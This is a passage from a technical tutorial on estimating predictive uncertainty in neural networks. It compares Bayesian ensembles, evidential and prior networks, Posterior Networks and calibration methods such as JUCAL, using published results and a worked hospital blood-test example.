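They also argue that good prediction and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict. On data from a noisy sine wave, a prior that allowed only periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, but it also gave low uncertainty far outside the data. That is justified if the function is periodic, so low uncertainty far from the data is a fault only when the prior knowledge behind it is wrong.

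Results for finite networks depend on both the architecture and the inference method. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent Gaussians. They trained networks on the middle part of a wavy one-dimensional function and tested them outside that part. They measured coverage, the share of test points whose true value falls inside the predicted interval.

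In ReLU networks, Monte Carlo gave smaller errors outside the range of the data, but its intervals were much too narrow, and their coverage fell to almost zero in wide networks. Variational inference covered the truth more often and improved with width. With sigmoid units, however, it failed in networks of 1,000 or more hidden units, even within the range of the data. It returned practically the prior, so its wide intervals there reflect a failure to learn, not sensible doubt about new inputs. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the Monte Carlo chains did not explore the whole posterior, so the narrow intervals do not show that the exact posterior would be equally narrow. Both methods are common, and a hospital that used only one could not tell how much of its uncertainty came from the method.

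### When members agree too much

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found in several experiments that mutual information was low when there were few training data and many weights. One would expect it to be high, because many different networks should fit the data. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet18 networks on parts of CIFAR-10. Additional data reduced the mutual information on test images, as expected, when there were more than about a thousand training images, but increased it when there were fewer.

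They then varied model size too, using simpler networks with two hidden layers. They compared ensembles of ten networks against dropout, which switches off random units at test time. On MNIST, larger networks had lower mutual information for the same training set. On CIFAR-10, mutual information was low in large networks trained on little data, where one would expect a peak, and this is the "hole" in the paper's title. Accuracy did not fall in the larger networks, so it would not have revealed the problem.

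The effect also harmed detection. Fellaji and Pennerath used mutual information to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers. The AUROC was below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data, so disagreement tended to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

They leave the cause open, but the length of training may have contributed. They report a fixed number of passes through the data, so a network with fewer examples would make fewer updates, and the members might not have moved far enough apart. The members would then be undecided and similar, with high expected entropy and low mutual information, which is the reverse of the corner pattern. A list of the members' entropies would distinguish the two.

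A small training set does not always lead to this failure. Raina and Schmah used variational inference with a tuned prior and 500 sampled networks. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing MNIST digits from pictures of clothing after training on 500 digits.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of a standard network | 0.524 |
| Largest logit of a standard network | 0.530 |
| Mutual information of the Bayesian network | 0.816 |
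| Entropy of the Bayesian average | 0.831 |
| Largest averaged logit of the Bayesian network | 0.917 |

The Bayesian scores did much better than the standard network's corresponding scores. The best score in the table comes from logits that Raina and Schmah averaged before applying softmax. They also found that scores based on logits tended to do better than scores based on probabilities, with one dataset of printed letters as a partial exception. This supports looking at logits in the fifth check, since softmax can discard useful differences.

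Fellaji and Pennerath's ensembles and Raina and Schmah's network differ in architecture, prior and inference method, so we can't tell which difference matters most. But low disagreement doesn't establish that an input is familiar. Before relying on mutual information, the hospital should test whether it rises on records known to be unusual.

### Whether the two scores measure different things

Reading expected entropy as noise and mutual information as ignorance assumes that the two can vary separately. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* with 19 uncertainty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For the twelve methods that produce a distribution over probability vectors, which the entropy split requires, they ranked the test images by each score and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99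 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

Some correlation is unavoidable. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so networks get less training on them, and both kinds of uncertainty should be higher there. Mucsányi and colleagues, who split uncertainty in a related way, estimated this unavoidable part at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two separate scores, the entropy of an ordinary network and a measure of how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. The much higher correlations must therefore come largely from the methods.

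These numbers also help to recognise the corner pattern. Along the ray in the blood example, expected entropy falls while mutual information rises. On ordinary test images the two scores mostly rise and fall together, so an input with low expected entropy and high mutual information should stand out. The hospital can plot both scores for its held-out patients and see whether the strange record lies apart from them.

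To test the noise estimates, Mucsányi and colleagues used images that several people had labelled. They took the entropy of each image's labels as its true noise, then compared the ranking of images by entropy with the ranking by each method's best score. Nearly all the correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46. A perfect score would still have a correlation below 1, because many images tie at the same level of disagreement, but the noise estimates are clearly rough even on familiar images. The methods' ranking on CIFAR-10 was also a poor guide to their ranking on ImageNet. The correlation between the two was 0.5 or less on nine of thirteen tasks.

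High correlation alone may be the wrong criterion, because valid estimates of the two uncertainties must be correlated to some degree, according to a proof by de Jong and colleagues that Toure and Stephens cite. A more direct test is to change one kind of uncertainty and see whether the estimate of the other stays the same. Toure and Stephens did this by adding label noise. When they trained a whole Bayesian network from scratch, the sum of their per-class scores reacted less to the noise than mutual information did. When they started from a pretrained network, both measures got considerably worse. Across their experiments, the quality of the approximate posterior mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

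The most direct test so far comes from Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outputs from known random functions with known noise, so they could compute the correct posterior over functions and compare each method's estimates with it. They varied the type of function, the noise and the coverage of the training data to create 312 regression tasks, and ran 17 methods ten times on each task.

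Their target is the posterior risk, the expected error of a model's prediction over all the functions that the data still allow. For squared error it has three parts:

risk = noise + posterior variance + (prediction − posterior mean)².

The noise is the aleatoric part, and the other two terms together are the epistemic part. If the variance is 4 and the prediction is 3 units away from the posterior mean, the epistemic part is 4 + 9 = 13. A method that estimates only the variance would report 4, even if its estimate were perfect. Most of the 17 methods had this weakness, and their scores followed the variance more closely than the full epistemic risk.

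The rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Two methods built on Gaussian processes did best on both, and an evidential network was among the worst. Wizgall and colleagues also corrected for the correlation between the true quantities. The true noise and posterior variance had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the two estimates of an ordinary neural ensemble, so by this standard the ensemble's estimates are not too strongly correlated. Some other methods showed excess correlation, which was generally larger when the target was the full epistemic risk. These tasks have no simplex, so they test the methods in general but not the corner pattern.

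Wizgall and colleagues added spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and helped keep distant inputs apart in the network's features. For four methods that derive epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, the correlation between their estimates and the true epistemic risk rose by 0.10 to 0.11. One of the four was a Laplace approximation, which gained more in deeper networks. Ensembles and dropout did not improve, because their epistemic score comes from disagreement between members.

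A final experiment separates distance from other kinds of unfamiliarity. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used the epistemic scores to detect red ones. Most red wines are far from the white ones in their chemical measurements, and a simple distance measure reached an AUROC of 0.98. The neural ensemble and several other methods reached 0.97. They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so that the reds differed only in how their features combined. The ensemble rose from sixth place to first, but its AUROC was only 0.67. The two Gaussian-process methods that had done best on the true uncertainties fell to 0.53 and 0.55. A hospital that wants to catch unit errors should therefore test its model on records with the wrong units, and test it separately on patients whose values are normal individually but unusual in combination.

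## Step five: compare with what evidential networks report at the same input

An evidential network has a single set of weights, so the hospital has no members to compare. For each patient, the network outputs the parameters of a distribution over the whole probability simplex, and the width of that distribution replaces disagreement between members. The uncertainty still splits into expected entropy and mutual information. Far from the training data, however, the result can be the opposite of what a posterior at the corners gives, with high expected entropy (label noise) and almost no mutual information (ignorance).

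### Parameters that work like counts

The distribution is nearly always a Dirichlet. For K classes it has K positive parameters α₁, …, α_K, and its density at a probability vector p is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) · … · p_K^(α_K − 1).

Let S be the sum of the Dirichlet parameters α_k. The probability of class k has mean m_k = α_k / S and variance m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1). Multiplying all the parameters by the same number greater than 1 therefore leaves the mean unchanged and narrows the distribution.

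The parameters of a Dirichlet behave like counts of labels. If the prior is a Dirichlet with parameters α_k and N_k patients have disease k, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet with parameters α_k + N_k. A prior with parameters (1, 1, 1) has a flat density over the triangle. After five patients with disease A and two with B, the parameters are (6, 3, 1) and the mean is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

Ulmer and colleagues give the expected entropy in closed form:

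expected entropy = Σ m_k [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For whole numbers the square bracket is a short sum of fractions. For (1, 1, 1) the result is 0.83 nats.

| Parameters | Mean | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (98, 1, 1) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.10 | 0.01 | Clear label |
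| (34, 34, 34) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.09 | 0.01 | Known label noise |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.83 | 0.27 | Ignorance |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.25 | 0.84 | Mass near corners and edges |

Dirichlet parameters below 1 make the density rise towards the edges and corners. A Dirichlet with the mean and roughly the variances of the five members in the blood example has parameters that add up to only about 0.07.

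### Evidence plus one

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax at the end of a classifier with a ReLU. The K outputs are then non-negative numbers e_k, which they call evidence, and the Dirichlet parameters are α_k = e_k + 1. Their ignorance score is

u = K / S.

The uncertainty u = K / S, where K is the number of classes and S is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. The remainder, 1 − u, is divided among the classes as belief masses e_k / S, where e_k is the evidence for class k. These terms come from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which allows some belief to remain unassigned to any particular answer. In the ten-class example in "Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty", a belief of 0.8 in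 one class leaves u = 0.2, so the parameters add up to 50 and the evidence for that class is 40.

The network learns from ordinary labels. Its main loss is the squared distance between the label and a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet, averaged over the Dirichlet. With y_k equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this is

Σ [(y_k − m_k)² + m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1)].

For a patient with disease A, eight units of evidence for A give a loss of 0.08, no evidence gives 0.83, and eight units for B give 1.53. A network that can't distinguish the diseases therefore has a lower loss when it outputs no evidence than when it makes a confident mistake.

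Sensoy and colleagues add a regulariser that penalises evidence for wrong classes. They set the parameter of the correct class to 1 and use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the resulting Dirichlet differs from the flat one. The eight units for B add a further 2.12 to the loss, while the eight for A add nothing. The regulariser's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network doesn't settle on zero evidence before it has learned anything.

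In tests by Sensoy and colleagues, an ordinary network classified a handwritten 1 as a 2, often with high confidence, when they rotated it by 60 to 100 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees. When tested on letters after training on digits, its average predictions were closer to the centre of the simplex than those of an ensemble, dropout and several Bayesian networks. To compare the methods fairly, they used the entropy of the average prediction for each one. This measures total uncertainty, so the result doesn't establish that the evidential network's output represents ignorance rather than noise. The survey by Ulmer and colleagues gives a small but more direct example. For an iris flower in the empty space between the three species, an evidential network gave an almost flat density, while an ensemble's predictions leaned towards two of the species.

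### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales (2018) proposed a related design a few months earlier in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. Their Dirichlet parameters are exponentials of the logits, α_k = exp(z_k), so the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output. Every ordinary classifier can therefore be read as outputting a Dirichlet, but training leaves its width undetermined because the usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the mean. For example, adding 5 to every logit multiplies all the parameters by about 148 without changing the mean.

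Malinin and Gales train the network to output a target Dirichlet distribution for each input. For an ordinary training example, the target is narrow and sits near the corner of the correct class. For an example from a second collection of unfamiliar inputs, the target is the flat Dirichlet with parameters (1, …, 1). The loss is the KL divergence between the target and the output. This method needs unfamiliar inputs for training, whereas the method of Sensoy and colleagues needs only the ordinary data.

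The flat target is meant to imitate what a good Bayesian network would do. Malinin and Gales write that Bayesian methods aim for members that agree near the training data and spread flat over the simplex for out-of-distribution inputs. Far from the data, ReLU members gather in the corners instead, so a prior network can differ from a Bayesian ReLU network even when both work as designed. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) points out that the loss and the training data specify the spread of a prior network, but not that of an ensemble.

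### What happens to the evidence far away

An evidential network applies a final ReLU to the outputs of a ReLU network. Far enough along a ray δx, the input stays in one linear region, where each output before the final ReLU is s_k δ + a_k. As δ grows, the evidence for a class therefore increases linearly if s_k is positive and drops to zero if s_k is negative. In the rare case where s_k is exactly zero, the evidence stays constant.

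If the evidence for the three diseases is (3δ, δ, 0), the parameters are (3δ + 1, δ + 1, 1) and the ignorance score is 3/(4δ + 3).

| δ | Parameters | Mean | Ignorance score | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2, 1) | (0.57, 0.29, 0.14) | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 10 | (31, 11, 1) | (0.72, 0.26, 0.02) | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 100 | (301, 101, 1) | (0.75, 0.25, 0.00) | 0.007 | 0.58 | 0.002 |
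| Limit | | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |

Read as counts, the output at δ = 100 is equivalent to having seen 300 patients with disease A and 100 with disease B, all with blood values like these, yet the training data contain no such patient. Even at δ = 10, the laboratory's unit error, the ignorance score is 0.43 for the correct record and 0.07 for the garbled one, so a hospital that sends uncertain cases to a specialist would send the correct record but not the garbled one.

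Along a ray, the mean class probabilities tend to the ratio of the positive slopes. An evidential network can therefore keep label noise constant at any ratio, whereas a softmax network needs two exactly equal slopes. If clerks record the wrong disease in 30% of cases at every distance, slopes in the ratio 7 to 3 describe this correctly. But the network would have to learn those slopes from labels near the training data, and its growing total evidence would still overstate how much anyone knows.

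If only one class has a positive slope, the mean goes to that class's corner. If no class does, all the evidence disappears and the network returns to the flat Dirichlet, as intended. Nothing in the architecture makes the second outcome likely. If the signs of ten slopes were independent coin flips, all ten would be negative about one time in a thousand. Training may change these odds, but the loss used by Sensoy and colleagues has no term for inputs beyond the training data.

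An evidential network with exponential parameters behaves like a single ordinary network. With the logits from the earlier three-disease example (0.3δ + 1.0, 0.5δ + 0.2 and 0.1δ + 0.6), the parameters add up to 7.7 at δ = 1, 241 at δ = 10 and about 6 × 10²¹ at δ = 100. At δ = 100, nearly all of the distribution is at the corner for disease B.

If all the logits fall with distance, the parameters shrink towards zero and K/S, a common ignorance score, grows without limit, which looks like extreme ignorance. But the mean is still the softmax output, so it goes to one corner and its entropy goes to zero. Mutual information, another common ignorance score, can't exceed that entropy, so it also goes to zero, which looks like no ignorance.

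The next table compares the limits with those of a set of Bayesian members.

| Model | Average prediction | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian members, corner weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 1.05 |
| Bayesian members, all in one corner | One corner | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU evidence, positive slopes 3 and 1 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.56 | 0 |
| ReLU evidence, one positive slope | One corner | 0 | 0 |
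| ReLU evidence, no positive slope | Centre | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Exponential parameters | One corner | 0 | 0 |

An evidential network with ReLU evidence can't split its density between corners, whatever the slopes. Its Dirichlet parameters are all at least 1, which makes the log density concave and rules out separate peaks. A hospital that replaced its five networks with one evidential network would therefore lose the pattern that revealed the problem. It could still multiply the record by several factors and track the total evidence. If the total rises as the record moves away from all known patients, the low ignorance score comes from extrapolation.

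### A test with unscaled images

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) ran essentially this test in *Posterior Network*. Their classifiers expect pixel values between 0 and 1, but they tested them on unfamiliar images with values between 0 and 255, which is the same as multiplying the images by δ = 255. The table shows how well the total evidence separated familiar digits from two unfamiliar collections, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, where 100 is perfect. The prior network's unfamiliar training inputs were uniform noise within the normal pixel range.

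| Unfamiliar images | Prior network | Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters | 53.8 | 94.6 |
| Japanese characters × 255 | 8.9 | 100.0 |
| Clothing | 72.2 | 97.2 |
| Clothing × 255 | 9.0 | 100.0 |

The first two rows differ only in scale, so scale must cause the fall from 53.8 to 8.9. This fall is consistent with evidence growing with distance, because the scaled images would then receive more evidence than real digits. Charpentier and colleagues likewise found that prior networks became more confident far from the data when trained without suitable unfamiliar examples.

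Better training examples helped only in part. A prior network whose training data included clothing separated ordinary clothing perfectly and still scored 87.5 on scaled clothing. On the scaled Japanese characters it scored 9.1, about as badly as the network trained on noise.

### Letting a density limit the evidence

The Posterior Network, which did well in both conditions, also outputs a Dirichlet, but it doesn't read the evidence directly from the last layer. An encoder network first turns the input into a short feature vector z. For each class, a normalising flow then estimates how densely the training examples of that class lie around z. (A normalising flow learns a density by passing a simple distribution through a series of invertible steps.) With N_k training examples of class k, the parameters are

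α_k = 1 + N_k · p(z | k).

A density must integrate to 1, so the evidence for a class integrates to exactly N_k over the feature space. Raising the evidence around the training examples lowers it elsewhere. An ordinary evidential network has no such constraint, so its total evidence over all inputs can be infinite.

Suppose the densities near some patients give the evidence (30, 10, 0), and therefore the parameters (31, 11, 1) from the worked example. If the densities fall by a factor of 1,000 further out, the parameters become (1.03, 1.01, 1) and the ignorance score is 0.99.

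Charpentier and colleagues also ran tests on tables of measurements, which are closer to blood values than images are. They removed two of eleven classes from a dataset of motor diagnostics and treated them as unfamiliar. The Posterior Network scored 88.7, an ensemble 50.6 and a prior network 38.1. Without its flows, the Posterior Network scored only 31.2, so the density accounts for most of the gain.

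Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, simplified the design and proved what happens far away. They use one density for all classes, which determines the total evidence n, and an ordinary softmax output χ, which determines how the evidence divides among the classes. If the prior has mean χ₀ and a total count of n₀, the mean of the result is

(n₀χ₀ + nχ) / (n₀ + n).

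The softmax output may still go to a corner, but it does no harm if n goes to zero.

The theorem applies to a ReLU encoder that computes Vx + a in each linear region, provided that the rows of V are linearly independent in every region and the density has bounded derivatives. Then for almost every x, the density at the features of δx tends to zero as δ grows, and the output returns to the prior.

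The density tends to zero along the ray because the feature vector in the final region, δVx + a, moves out to infinity unless Vx is zero. A density that integrates to 1 and has bounded derivatives must vanish at infinity. Otherwise it would contain infinitely many bumps of at least a certain size, since the bounded derivatives keep the bumps from becoming ever narrower. The argument doesn't require V to have independent rows, only that V is not entirely zero in the final region. It fails if every feature becomes constant along the ray, for instance because all the units of one layer switch off, or if the encoder ends in a bounded function such as tanh. The features then stay within a limited region, where the density may be high.

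The theorem's guarantee covers only inputs far from the training data. An unfamiliar photograph may have features close to those of a training class, and the network then assigns it plenty of evidence. With a larger image network trained on CIFAR-10, the Posterior Network scored 77.7 on ordinary house numbers and 99.3 on the same kind of images at 255 times the scale. For the hospital, a unit error would be easier to detect than an unusual combination of normal values.

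Even when an evidential network returns to its prior, the expected entropy does not measure label noise. It depends on the prior the modeller chose, and is 0.83 nats for (1, 1, 1), 1.07 for (10, 10, 10) and 0.25 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). All three priors have the same mean, and the training data play no part in choosing between them. The prior still has an advantage over ReLU members in the corners, because the modeller states it explicitly.

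### Corners on purpose

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, train a prior network to put its mass near the corners and edges of the simplex for unfamiliar inputs. They argue that flat distributions are too easy to confuse with the output for ambiguous but familiar examples. When several classes overlap, the usual training divides the target evidence among them, which makes the Dirichlet wider. An ambiguous example might get Dirichlet parameters (10, 10, 10) and an unfamiliar one (3, 3, 3), with mutual information of 0.03 and 0.10 respectively. Giving the unfamiliar example (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) instead raises its mutual information to 0.84.

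Their parameters are again exponentials of the logits, so values below 1 require negative logits. During training, one term raises the logits on familiar examples and lowers them on unfamiliar ones, while a cross-entropy term keeps the mean near the centre for the unfamiliar examples. Like the original prior networks, they need to be given unfamiliar examples during training.

Nandy and colleagues compared the corner version with an otherwise identical network trained towards flat distributions. When they used mutual information to detect unfamiliar photographs, the corner version had the higher AUROC in all nine comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.035. For a CIFAR-100 classifier shown images from TinyImageNet, the AUROC was 0.945 for the corner version, 0.922 for the flat version, 0.838 for an earlier prior network and 0.696 for an ensemble. Most of the gain over the earlier methods therefore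 came from other parts of the training, and training towards the corners added a little more.

These results support using corner distributions to detect unfamiliar inputs, but they don't show that a corner distribution represents ignorance better than a flat one. The 0.25 nats of expected entropy at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) don't mean that photographs outside all the classes have nearly clean labels. Users also need to know which convention a network follows. Differential entropy, which is high for flat densities, is a common score for detecting unfamiliar inputs with ordinary prior networks. On TinyImageNet images it gave the CIFAR-10 version of the corner network an AUROC of 0.06, because it nearly always scored unfamiliar images lower than familiar ones.

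The signal probably disappears far along a ray, because with exponential parameters the mutual information normally falls to zero there. A Bayesian ReLU network may therefore still divide between corners at a distance where a network trained to do so no longer does. Nandy and colleagues tested other photo collections, where this limit far along a ray need not matter.

### What the losses reward

Far from the data, the network's evidence is extrapolated. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that the usual losses don't train a network to represent its ignorance faithfully near the data either. Each label is a sample from the true class probabilities, so we can estimate those probabilities from enough labels. But there is no true Dirichlet to sample from, because the Dirichlet describes what the learner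 knows, and no training label records that.

In the simple case of tossing one coin repeatedly, they set two conditions for a loss. The uncertainty in the best-fitting distribution should shrink, on average, as the number of tosses grows. With unlimited tosses, the distribution should concentrate on the coin's true probability of heads.

An averaged loss without a regulariser fails the first condition. If S grows while the mean stays fixed, the first term of the squared loss above stays the same and the second, m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1), shrinks, so the best value of S is infinite. After seven heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting distribution is a point at 0.7, the same as after 7,000 heads in 10,000. Bengs and colleagues prove this for every convex loss, and the usual losses are convex.

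A regulariser that penalises distance from the flat distribution prevents this collapse, but its weight λ then determines the uncertainty. With cross-entropy and the same penalty on every example, one can solve for the best Dirichlet exactly. If f_k is the share of labels in class k, its parameters are

α_k = 1 + f_k / λ.

The total evidence is 1/λ, however many patients the data contain. With λ = 1, the network should behave as though it had seen one patient, and with λ = 0.00001, the value Charpentier and colleagues used, as though it had seen 100,000. The limited budget of their densities can keep the network's actual evidence below that. Setting λ to 1 divided by the number of examples gives the correct Bayesian answer for a coin. Bengs and colleagues consider a λ that decreases with the amount of data, but object that someone outside the network would then control its uncertainty.

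Bengs and colleagues prove that the failure occurs when λ is above one bound or below a lower one. The two bounds may not meet, so some values between them may avoid the failure, although Bengs and colleagues expect that sharper proofs would narrow the gap.

Their simulation is less damaging to evidential networks than their theory. They measured the entropy of the best-fitting distribution on a scale where 0 is a single point and 9.97 is flat. For a fair coin with λ = 1, the entropy fell from 9.6 after 10 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, as it should. If the penalty had applied to every example, the entropy would hardly have changed. The values depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, 100 tosses with λ = 1 and 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 both give 8.19. This suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, which amounts to ordinary Bayesian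 updating with the data weighted by 1/λ. The fault the theory identifies is therefore specific to applying a fixed penalty to each example, though that is how people train these networks.

The regulariser of Sensoy and colleagues differs slightly, because it does not penalise evidence for the correct class. Suppose there are two diseases, B and C. If every patient in some region has B, their full loss keeps falling as the evidence for B grows, so the ignorance score should go to zero even with three patients. If 70% have B and 30% have C, minimising the loss numerically gives 0.85 units of evidence for B and none for C. The mean for B is then 0.65, a little below the true 0.70. The ignorance score is 0.70 and stays there however many more patients a hospital collects. A score meant to measure missing knowledge is therefore high wherever labels are noisy.

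These calculations describe the best possible fit at one input. A real network shares its weights across inputs and stops training before it reaches the optimum, so its evidence may still be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The detection results of Sensoy and colleagues and of Charpentier and colleagues are consistent with that, and Bengs and colleagues did not test detection. Both kinds of result can hold, because evidence can rank inputs usefully even if its values don't measure amounts of knowledge. An evidential network did badly in the comparison by Wizgall and colleagues, which gives some reason to doubt the ranking too, at least in regression.

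Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, repeat the objections that many evidential losses fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty as data accumulate and that unfamiliar training examples may be unavailable or inadequate. They also mention limitations of posterior networks with normalising flows. They promote a rival approach in which a model outputs sets of probability distributions, and their main detection comparison is with Bayesian and ensemble methods. The paper is therefore better evidence that researchers still hold these objections than that the rival approach avoids them.

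## Step six: choose a correction, and know which quantity it corrects

A hospital may want a correction to give it sensible averaged predictions or a sensible estimate of label noise. A doctor who has to treat a patient needs the averaged prediction. If a wrong treatment is ten times as bad as getting a second opinion, the hospital should get a second opinion whenever the highest averaged probability is below 0.9, whether the doubt comes from label noise or ignorance. The noise estimate is useful for choosing between a new laboratory test and more labelled records.

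Most published corrections target the averaged prediction. Some make the members disagree more, which usually leaves the noise estimate near zero. Others make every member assign equal probability to all classes, which raises the noise estimate to its maximum. Neither kind uses information about labels far from the training data.

### Variance that outgrows the logits

The averaged prediction of a Bayesian ReLU network can remain very confident far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to the finite number of ReLU units. Beyond the last breakpoint no further unit switches on, so the variance can grow only like δ². Their infinite-feature extension adds infinitely many ReLU units.

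With a single input x, the added units have the form max(0, x − c), with breakpoints c spread evenly over all positive numbers and independent Gaussian weights. Only the units with c below x are on, so in the limit of ever closer breakpoints the variance of their sum is

σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³ / 3,

where σ² is a constant that the user tunes. Mirror images of these units cover negative inputs. With several inputs, the method averages the variances from the separate inputs, so one extreme blood value is enough to add variance.

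The added variance is zero at the origin and tiny nearby. If the hospital centres and scales its data so that ordinary patients lie close to the origin, it can apply the method to an already trained network. For each sampled network, it computes the logits, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, and applies softmax as usual. The mean logits do not change.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the averaged prediction then tends to 1/K for each of K classes. Their proof linearises the network and uses a multiclass version of the probit approximation. A more direct argument needs neither, and it also shows how the individual members behave. Far out, a member's logit for class k is s_k δ + a_k plus a random term whose standard deviation grows like δ^1.5. The member's own slope and constant terms become negligible relative to the random term, so the class with the largest random term has the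 largest logit. By symmetry, this is each class equally often. The gap between the two largest logits also grows like δ^1.5, so nearly every member is at a corner, with 1/K of them at each.

The corners therefore fill faster than before. Take the two-class example with mean slope m = 0.5 and standard deviation s = 1, and add a variance of δ³ to the logit difference. Its total variance is then δ² + δ³. The earlier formula for the expected entropy still applies, with the new standard deviation in place of sδ:

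| δ | Averaged probability, without | Averaged probability, with | Expected entropy, without | Expected entropy, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.012 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.0012 | 0.00004 |

At δ = 100 the averaged prediction is close to the ideal 0.50, and the noise estimate is about a ninth of what it was. The random terms come from a prior that the training labels almost never update, so they provide no evidence that labels far from the training data are clean.

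The experiments confirm the improvement in the average. Kristiadi and colleagues scaled up 1,000 test images from each of four datasets. With a last-layer Laplace posterior alone, the predictions never quite reached equal probabilities, and on MNIST the confidence stayed far above the ideal 10%. With the extension, confidence reached the ideal level at a fairly small scale factor and hardly changed on the unscaled images.

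The cubic variance grows slowly near the data, so on its own it adds little uncertainty for unfamiliar images of normal brightness. Kristiadi and colleagues addressed these by also placing the infinite features on the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie far from the training images even if it is close to them in pixel space. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar when the threshold accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

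| Training data | Ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | With extension | With extension, also tuned on noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.0 | 24.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| SVHN | 11.3 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 65.8 | 63.0 |

Except on MNIST, the gains are modest unless the tuning includes noise images, and including them made the probabilities on familiar images slightly less accurate. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this trade-off to using one constant σ² per layer, which cannot give high variance to outliers and low variance to training images close by. These results all concern averaged confidence, and the researchers did not test the split between noise and ignorance.

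### Rescaling the disagreement between members

JUCAL, the calibration method of Heiss and colleagues, treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It takes the logits f_m(x) of M members and their mean f̄(x), and predicts

p̄(x) = (1/M) Σ softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄(x) + c₂ f_m(x)] / c₁ ).

The constant c₁ is a temperature, which the method applies to each member before averaging. The constant c₂ multiplies each member's distance from the mean logits. Setting c₂ = 0 makes all members identical, c₂ = 1 leaves them unchanged, and c₂ = 2 doubles the distances between them.

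The method chooses the two constants by grid search on labelled validation data. For each pair, it computes the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p̄ for the correct label. It then searches a finer grid within 20% of the pair with the lowest value. The search needs only the members' outputs, so it also works on samples from a Bayesian posterior. It took about 13 minutes on an ordinary processor for 50 members and 112,000 validation texts.

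Heiss and colleagues describe c₁ as mainly calibrating aleatoric uncertainty and c₂ as mainly calibrating epistemic uncertainty, and acknowledge that each also affects the other. In the blood example the side effects are large:

| c₁ | c₂ | Averaged prediction | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | 0.112 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 2 | (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | 0.003 | 1.052 |
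| 4 | 1 | (0.28, 0.36, 0.36) | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | (0.17, 0.42, 0.42) | 1.03 | 0 |

A doctor would draw much the same conclusion from all four averages, but the noise estimate ranges from almost zero to nearly the maximum of 1.10. The validation data contain no labels for patients like this one, so fitting to them cannot establish which row is right. The fitted constants are the ones that suit ordinary patients, and the correction applies them to every patient.

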